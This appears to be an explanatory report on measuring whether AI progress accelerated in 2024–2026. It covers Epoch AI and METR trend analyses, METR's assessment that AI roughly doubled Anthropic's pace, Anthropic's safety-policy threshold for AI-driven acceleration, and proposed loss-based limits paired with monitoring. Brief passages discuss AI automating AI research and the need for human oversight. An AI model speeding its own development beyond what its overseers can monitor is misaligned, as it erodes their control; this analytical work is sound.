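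Splitting the data by type of model avoids searching thousands of dates, because the dividing line comes from a known change in how companies built their models. But Epoch AI chose that line after seeing the results, and at about the same time companies were also using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power to run each model.

The jump may explain why the joined lines put the ECI's bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Joined lines can't include a jump, so the steeper line has to start early to reach the higher level in time. The April 2024 bend is therefore weak evidence that anything changed that month.

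WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, which would explain the lack of acceleration. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a real change of pace.

The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and they include many of the same models, so they don't independently confirm one another. Within those fields, the case for a faster pace is strong, and the pace has lasted. By September 2026, Epoch AI's data included 13 record-setting reasoning models, and their scores were still rising in a straight line at 14 points a year.

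### Mythos Preview and the models after it

The claim of a second break first drew wide attention when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's estimates, the size of the break depends heavily on its assumed date. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope on Anthropic's index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9x). With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.3x). The larger figure depends mainly on the scores of two models released two months apart. If each score had an error of 2 points, the slope between them would have a standard error of 17 points a year.

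Todd treated Mythos Preview as a single data point with four possible explanations. First, it might be a fluke or a sign that Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the ECI. Second, Anthropic might have increased its training computation by an amount it couldn't keep repeating. The model's price was about five times higher, which suggested it was about five times larger. Third, AI might be learning general skills that make long tasks progressively easier. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two explanations most plausible but couldn't rule out the others.

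He also named results that would help to decide, including the model's 80% time horizon, which he expected to be about 6 hours. METR later estimated it at 4 hours, below his forecast but two doublings above the one hour he gave for Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, two months of progress would account for only half a doubling. If each estimate has a standard error of half a doubling, the extra 1.5 doublings are about twice the standard error of the difference, so the jump was probably real.

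Todd's next test was whether the following one or two big releases would also be above trend on the ECI. The table compares four later public models with the straight line Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI score | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
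| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |

All four are inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction band, and the last two set no record. But Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 to fit the line, so recent progress had already made it steeper. Fitting the earlier and later records separately gives a fairer comparison. The eight records from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, rose by 12.6 points a year. The five from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 rose by 16.7 points a year. The later slope is 1.3 times the earlier one, but the 4.1-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5, so it could be noise.

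The frontier gained 9.4 points on the public ECI between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5. It would have gained 7 at the old pace and 14 if the pace had doubled. The result is compatible with steady progress or a modest acceleration, but hard to reconcile with a second doubling of the frontier's pace.

Time horizons don't show a second doubling of the pace either. If the pace had doubled again, the doubling time would have fallen from 89 days to about six weeks. Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at 3.6 months in November 2026, using their new task suite. But an estimate averaged over a long period would dilute a recent change, so this is only weak evidence against one.

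### What can fake or hide a break

A new task suite can change the measured pace even when the models stay the same, as METR's move to TH1.1 did. The risk is greatest when an analyst measures old models on one suite and new models on another, because any mismatch between the suites then coincides with the suspected change of pace. Testing some of the same models on both suites would reveal the mismatch.

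Saturation is more likely to hide a change of pace. When the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* warned that this was close to the most METR could measure. A faster trend beyond that point could have gone undetected until METR added longer tasks.

Counting only record-setters introduces a subtler error, because luck helps a model set a record and more releases mean more chances for a lucky score. Suppose companies release equally good models, and each score has a random error of 2 points. The top score among five models will on average be 2.3 points above their true ability, and the top score among twenty will be 3.7 points above it. Releasing twenty such models a year instead of five would therefore raise the record by 1.4 points without any improvement in the models. That is a tenth of a year's progress on the ECI, too little to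 explain the 2024 break but a noticeable part of a difference as small as 4 points a year.

Release dates distort the measured pace of progress when the delay between training and release changes. If companies cut that delay by three months over a year, the public would see 15 months of progress in 12, and the pace would seem 25% faster. Longer safety tests would have the opposite effect. Todd counted Mythos Preview as six months of progress in two, but noted that it would be six months in three if the full release took another month, which would reduce the apparent speed-up from 3x to 2x.

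Unreleased models can show progress not yet seen in public models, but they make it even harder to date models consistently. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's assessment finished training between July and October 2026. If an analyst dated such models by the end of training and older ones by release, the newest part of the trend would look too steep.

The choice of models can also change which explanation fits. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace, but he argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the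 old one matched the data well. A line that changed slope without a jump would attribute the whole gain to the slope and so exaggerate how much faster progress had become.

A company that is catching up can accelerate while the frontier keeps its old pace. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled their pace. OpenAI did so in 2024 and came to dominate the frontier, and Anthropic did so in late 2025 and caught up. The frontier did not double its pace twice, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same change in training, made later.

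Epoch AI's scores broadly support this account. OpenAI gained under 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 21 in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic's public models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then 22 a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. In the second period, Anthropic gained 15.6 points and the frontier gained 12.5, so about a fifth of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier. Catching up explains why Anthropic improved faster than the frontier, but whether it explains all of Anthropic's acceleration depends on how fast its models improve after it takes the lead.

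Revenue can mislead in a similar way. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so growth in the total sped up partly because Anthropic's share was increasing.

One unusually large training run can also steepen a trend, especially if its model comes last. With five scores spread evenly over a year, raising only the last by 4 points adds 3.2 points a year to the slope. On a trend of 14 points a year, that looks like an acceleration of 23%. Scores from the next models would show whether the pace had really changed. If the run only brought forward gains the company would have made later, progress should slow until scores return to the old trend.

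The table lists observations that would help to separate a lasting acceleration from these alternatives.

| Evidence | Would support acceleration | Would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Public frontier | Several records in a row, from more than one company, beat the range predicted from earlier data | New records stay on the old line, or return to its slope after one jump |
| Break test | Two lines predict later models better than one, even after a correction for the date search | The break disappears when the analyst drops one model or moves the date slightly |
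| Task suite | The pace rises on a fixed set of tasks that the best models still often fail | The pace changes only where one suite replaces another |
| Dates | The pace rises when the analyst dates every model by the end of its training | Only release dates show the rise, because companies now release models sooner |
| Individual companies | A company keeps its faster pace after it takes the lead | A company slows to the frontier's old pace once it catches up |
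| Training runs | Progress stays fast without another unusual increase in computation | One very large run accounts for most of the gain |
| Other fields | Tasks that need expert judgement also improve faster than before | Only mathematics and programming speed up |
| Real work | Success on a fixed mix of workplace tasks rises faster than before | Benchmarks speed up while work lags further behind, as Naam argues is happening at OpenAI |

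## Did progress at Anthropic speed up after October 2025?

Anthropic's public models improved faster after the autumn of 2025, but the company hadn't released its newest models, so it's impossible to tell from the public ones whether the faster pace lasted. METR obtained data on the unreleased models and concluded, in an assessment published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that the company's use of AI was probably the main reason.

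### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae. Zvi quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, headcount, the amount of code teams merged, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees, though not about particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers met with them frequently and did some of the analysis.

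Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, so it relied largely on scores that Anthropic had measured. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

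In its report, METR labels the three newest models as Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express. METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

### What do the ratios compare?

Press reports and commentary on the assessment give four different figures for the speed-up. Each describes a different comparison.

| Speed-up | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 with growth before then | METR, quoted by Zvi |
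| About 2x (perhaps 1.3 or 3) | Pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, on well-specified tasks | METR, quoted by Zvi |
| 1.1x to 2.9x | Results from different ways of analysing the benchmarks | Lorica |
| 1.4x | Result when the analysis includes other developers' models | Lorica |

The interval around 1.9x extends further above the estimate than below it, as often happens when the old pace is uncertain. For example, if Anthropic's scores now rise by 28.5 points a year and used to rise by 15, the ratio is 1.9. An old pace of 12 would make the ratio 2.4, and an old pace of 18 would make it 1.6.

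Anthropic's April estimate, also 1.9, covered less than five months of faster progress and depended heavily on Mythos Preview. If the company had returned to its old pace after that, six more months of data would have lowered the ratio by roughly a quarter. METR's later estimate is no lower, which is good evidence that Mythos Preview was part of a sustained speedup rather than a single jump.

METR's figure of about 2x is a judgement of the pace at the end of the period, while 1.9x is an average over the year. If the pace had risen steadily from 1x in October 2025 and averaged 1.9x, it would have reached 2.8x a year later. METR's central estimate better fits a single change of pace that then held, although its wider range allows for a steady rise. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project accept the estimate of about 2x, but the team still disagrees about it.

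The 95% interval mainly describes random error within one method of analysis. Lorica's range of 1.1x to 2.9x shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of method, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration. So the published interval makes the finding look somewhat more certain than it is.

### Was Anthropic catching up?

Catching up with rivals explains only a small part of the change. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best public model was about 3 points behind the frontier in the autumn of 2025. If closing that gap accounted for 3 of the 28.5 points in the example, the other 25.5 would still amount to 1.7 times the old pace. AECI points may not equal Epoch AI's points exactly, but a gap this small would not explain a doubling.

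Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. METR lists this among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, according to the German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. If the normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, the same recent progress would be only 1.4 times as fast as normal. Lorica gives the same figure for the analysis with other developers' models, and unusually slow earlier progress at Anthropic is one possible explanation.

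The 1.4x figure also covers several companies together, so Anthropic could have sped up by more. But other developers also had unreleased models in the autumn of 2026. If the analysis included only their public models, it missed their latest progress, and the industry's speed-up could be larger than 1.4x.

### Can Anthropic's own index be trusted?

Anthropic chooses the benchmarks in the AECI and could train its models on similar tasks. If it did, scores would rise faster than general ability. METR saw sample tasks and the answers used to grade them, which would help it notice badly designed tests but not necessarily training on similar tasks.

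The public ECI is a better check because Epoch AI controls it. On that index, Anthropic's public models improved about 1.7 times as fast after Claude Sonnet 4.5 as before it, so most of the speedup appears even without the unreleased models.

Both indices consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work. For this reason, METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and said it was less certain about broader ones. It also noted that growth in AECI scores has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, which is an error in the opposite direction. The size of either error is unknown. The evidence for a doubling is much better for programming and similar tasks than for research that depends on judgement, where models were still weak in METR's other tests.

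### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic could still have used more computation every year. If a company quadruples its training computation each year, the increase helps equally before and after a change of pace, so it can't explain the change. METR's conclusion weakens Todd's suggestion that Mythos Preview was ahead of trend because Anthropic had increased its computation by an unusually large amount.

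METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae and Lorica. This is a share of the increase in pace, so most of Anthropic's total progress could still have other causes. If the pace has risen from 1x to 2x, AI accounts for 0.8x of the increase. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2x, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2) as it would otherwise be. The next table repeats the calculation for the ends of METR's range.

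| Pace compared with before | Pace without AI's contribution | How much faster AI makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.1x |

The table assumes that AI did not speed up research before October 2025. Anthropic's researchers were already using AI tools by then, so the figures in the last column are probably somewhat too low.

The 80% applies only to October 2026. METR thinks that other causes played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. This is compatible with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic adopted a training change OpenAI had made earlier. Such a change could have started the acceleration, and AI tools could have kept it going.

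Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them, and less by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that this could soon change. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He added that METR had found AI unable to make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

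### Are Anthropic's employees twelve times as productive?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model in October estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure employees had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had similar doubts in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

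The wording of a survey question can matter a lot. In another survey, on general AI use at work, respondents told METR (2026) that the tools had made them a median of 3 times as fast, but had raised the value of their work by a median of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people can use AI for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but if colleagues needed only two of them, the work is much less than ten times as valuable.

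Records of code avoid the problems of self-reporting, but the amount of code is an imperfect measure of output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents alone must have at least doubled researchers' effective output. This was a personal analysis, and some colleagues at METR dispute it. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the gain is smaller.

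All of these sources suggest a real improvement, but their estimates range from under 2x to 12x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that 12x is close to the roughly 10x gain in research labour that she thinks a doubling of progress would require. She calls her 10x figure very uncertain, and the polls are weak evidence, so the match adds little support.

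### What did Anthropic redact?

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR published the AECI ratio and its interval, and outsiders can partly check them against Epoch AI's scores. Readers have to take two of METR's other conclusions largely on trust. The first is that AI is the main cause of the continuing acceleration. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this. The second is that METR had seen no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of computation, data or new ideas, for the next 12 months. Zvi reports that Anthropic redacted this analysis too. METR said it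 was not confident of the second conclusion, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed data.

METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. It also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Zvi reads METR's report less cautiously and takes the redacted evidence to be stronger than the published evidence.

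METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration. They thought that new ideas become harder to find and that progress depends heavily on computation, so a marked speed-up would require an unusual increase in something else. Because they changed their minds after seeing the data, their judgement is somewhat more credible than if they had found what they predicted. It could still be wrong if the data Anthropic gave them contained errors.

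McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that helping competitors go faster would increase the risks METR was worried about. The second argument is plausible for training methods, which competitors could copy. It is harder to apply to an overall figure such as AI's share of the acceleration, and Anthropic did let METR publish that estimate. The commercial argument is also difficult for outsiders to assess, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

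### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for developing more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Cotra summarises the July 2026 version as having two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The second is that AI, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs, is a plausible cause of the increase.

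Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had described the acceleration in several ways.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's statement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Research is significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as without it | Benzinga |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | A speed-up of at least 1.5x | Zvi |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | AECI growth 1.7 times the old rate | Infobae |
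| Early November | Share-offering filing | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold | Cotra |

The August statement, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), compares research with and without AI, while the threshold compares present progress with past progress. The two ratios can differ. In the middle row of the earlier table, progress has doubled, but AI makes it only 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The September figure is a minimum, so it doesn't rule out a doubling either.

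After reading a private version of the August report and other internal data, METR nevertheless said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

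Anthropic acknowledged in its November filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. The company had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it was still assessing them. It also said it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

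Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The threshold's wording gives her some support, because the company only has to *expect* a doubling and AI only has to be a *plausible* cause. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration is stronger than that second condition requires.

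The doubling is less certain. If we treat METR's 95% interval as a range of probabilities, the chance that the true AECI ratio is above 2 is about 40%. The threshold also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. And the threshold's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate, which could be higher than the average rate before October 2025. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year, it would need to reach 36 points a year to cross the threshold, and a current pace of 28.5 would be 1.6 times the baseline.

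On the published evidence, Anthropic is probably close to the threshold, but nobody outside the company can tell which side it is on. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood relative to the policy. To settle the question, that analysis would have to state which earlier period Anthropic uses as its baseline and how fast its models improved during that period.

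## What could make AI progress speed up?

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but companies can also speed up progress by buying more computing power, finding better methods or moving money into a neglected stage of training. A one-time shift in spending raises the pace only until the shift is complete. AI could in principle keep raising it, because each better model makes researchers even faster.

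### Computation multiplied by better methods

Analysts combine the two main inputs to a model into effective compute, E. It equals the computation used in training, C, multiplied by the gains from better methods, A:

E = C · A

If companies use 4 times as much computation each year, and better methods make each calculation worth 3 times as much, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The yearly factors multiply, so the growth rates, which are their logarithms, add up:

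g_E = g_C + g_A

If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of points to an index such as the ECI, then doubling g_E, the exponential growth rate of effective compute, doubles the number of points gained per year.

Growth in training computation has clearly sped up once. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the computation used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law. After that it doubled about every 6 months, so yearly growth rose from 1.5x to 4x. The earlier growth came mostly from cheaper chips, and companies later added to it by spending more on each model. Epoch AI's more recent estimates for frontier models are 4x to 5x a year, close to the post-2010 rate. Because this growth has been steady, it can't explain why progress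 at the frontier sped up in 2024.

Individual companies can depart from this trend. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. If the largest training runs had grown 4x a year from then, they would have reached nearly 2 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026, about twenty times Kaplan's figure. Some of these Claude models are deliberately small, but the gap suggests that much of their improvement came from better methods.

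### Why estimates of better methods range from 3x to 60x

Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less computation a later model needs to match an earlier one. Published estimates differ widely, partly because researchers define a match differently.

| Study | What the later model has to match | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy at predicting text | About 3x |
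| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Ability estimated from many benchmarks | About 6x |
| Aaron Scher, 2025 | A capability that a frontier model had already reached | 16x to 60x |

The 3x figure comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023. The computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Text prediction mostly reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Benchmark scores also depend on later training in following instructions, solving problems and using tools, which helps explain the higher figure of 6x.

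Scher measured how quickly other models caught up with a capability after the frontier had reached it. Suppose a large model reaches some score with 1,000 units of computation, and a year later a small model trained partly on the large model's answers matches it with 25. That is a 40-fold saving, but it leaves out the computation used to build the large model. A developer trying to set a new record has no stronger model to learn from, so it can't expect to save as much.

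The gain can also depend on a model's size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that some of the most important inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save far more computation in large models than in small ones. If so, no single yearly figure applies to every developer.

### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to reward a model for solving problems. RL used little computation at first, so companies could increase RL computation much faster than their total computation. Suppose total training computation grows 4x a year, and a company raises RL's share from 1% to 7% in one year and to 50% in the next. RL computation then grows about 28x in each of those years. After that, RL's share has little room left to rise, so RL computation can grow only about as fast as the total. The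 models keep their gains but improve more slowly.

A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* applied this reasoning to METR's chart and thought that RL had almost caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5. If the boost ended there, it would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

The slowdown hasn't appeared. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier was still rising at 14 points a year in September 2026, more than a year after GPT-5. RL may have had more room to grow than the commenter thought, or another source of progress may have taken over. Epoch AI also cautions that RL was only one of several changes in 2024, so it may not explain all of that year's acceleration.

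The 2024 break shows that the pace can roughly double without much help from AI. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with it, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic's later break also began without much help from AI, though METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since.

### OpenAI's pretraining series

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that leaves RL out. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should track how well their models predict text after pretraining alone. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

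loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the token that came next a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
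| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge at losses below 0.8, although the differences in loss look small. Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge at 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on this loss, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough.

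*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two joined lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is so large partly because pretraining had barely improved for years. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out about a year apart. The pace in 2026 was only about twice as fast as that.

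In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that both the standstill and the sudden fall happened because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages 0.04 a year between GPT-4's release and November 2026, which is nearly twice the earlier rate instead of seven times that rate.

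OpenAI explains the steeper fall similarly. Free Press Journal reports that the company attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The series is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up, but weak evidence that AI caused the speedup.

Loss is also a poor guide to a finished model's ability. Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and warned that loss doesn't capture what a model learns in RL. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models on the AECI.

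| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could lead developers to rely more on RL, and that they could manipulate the measure.

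Loss can also fall faster without a matching speedup in capabilities. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell much faster than before, but GPT-6 Astra's ECI score in September was less than a point above the trend for reasoning models. Someone tracking only loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024 and expected a much larger one in 2026.

Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, so the series mainly measures how well the models predict code. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested comparing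 other companies' models by loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on token size.

### How much faster must researchers work to double the pace?

AI can speed up progress by helping researchers find better methods, but the overall pace rises by much less than the boost to research labour. Cotra works out how large that boost would have to be to double the pace.

She starts with effective compute. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Let s be the share of the old growth rate that came from methods. To double the total, methods must improve m times as fast, where

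(1 − s) + m · s = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

Methods would have to improve 3 times as fast if they supplied half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. These figures match Cotra's estimate of about 2.5 to 3 times.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies inputs raised to fixed powers. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, each has a power of one half:

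pace of methods ∝ (labour)^½ · (experiment compute)^½

Labour therefore has to rise by a factor of m² if experiment compute follows its old path. For m between 2.5 and 3, that factor is 6.25 to 9.

Cotra widens this to 4x to 9x because METR's doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. That makes m equal to 1 + 0.7/s, or 2.1 to 2.4 for the same shares, and the uplift about 4x to 6x.

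The same formula works for the estimates of progress in methods. The table assumes that training computation grows 4.5x a year and that AI doubles the pace.

| Yearly gain from methods | Share of growth from methods | How much faster methods must improve | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 42% | 3.4x | 11x |
| 6x | 54% | 2.8x | 8x |
| 16x | 65% | 2.5x | 6.5x |
| 60x | 73% | 2.4x | 5.6x |

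The last two rows probably underestimate the uplift, because they are based on how fast other models catch up instead of how fast the frontier advances.

Sustaining the faster pace takes more and more labour, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Suppose that at the old pace, the labour needed doubled every year, and companies met the need by hiring. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, the need grows by 2.5 doublings a year. Hiring still supplies one, so AI has to supply the other 1.5. Over six months, that raises the required uplift by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, from 6.25x to 10.5x. This is why Cotra tentatively puts the required uplift at 10x after several months of faster progress.

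A 10x uplift is also a larger change than a tenfold increase in staff. Ten people can't do ten times as much useful work as one person, because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Cotra compares the uplift to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside.

### What does eight times more code imply?

In the July 2026 METR note on Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, Kwa also used a Cobb-Douglas function, this time to combine coding with the rest of a researcher's work. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and now produce M times as much code with no other help from AI, the labour uplift is

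U = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, U is √8, or 2.8x.

This assumes a particular elasticity of substitution between code and other work, which is how easily one can replace the other. Kwa tried other values, and the result hardly changed.

| Elasticity | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
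| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code can't easily replace other work, researchers gain little from extra code and move their time elsewhere. Output would then rise eightfold only if AI made coding far faster, which would free a lot of time. If code can replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel when output rises by about e², or 7.4 times, and Anthropic's eightfold figure happens to be close to that.

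The estimate is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the uplift is 2.3x to 2.7x. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Code that researchers write mainly because they enjoy it would lower the uplift further.

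The 2.8x uplift estimate could also be too low. It would rise to 3.2x if AI made the rest of the work just 1.3 times as fast. Staff surveys give figures from about 2x to 4x, though METR (2026) recommends caution with those.

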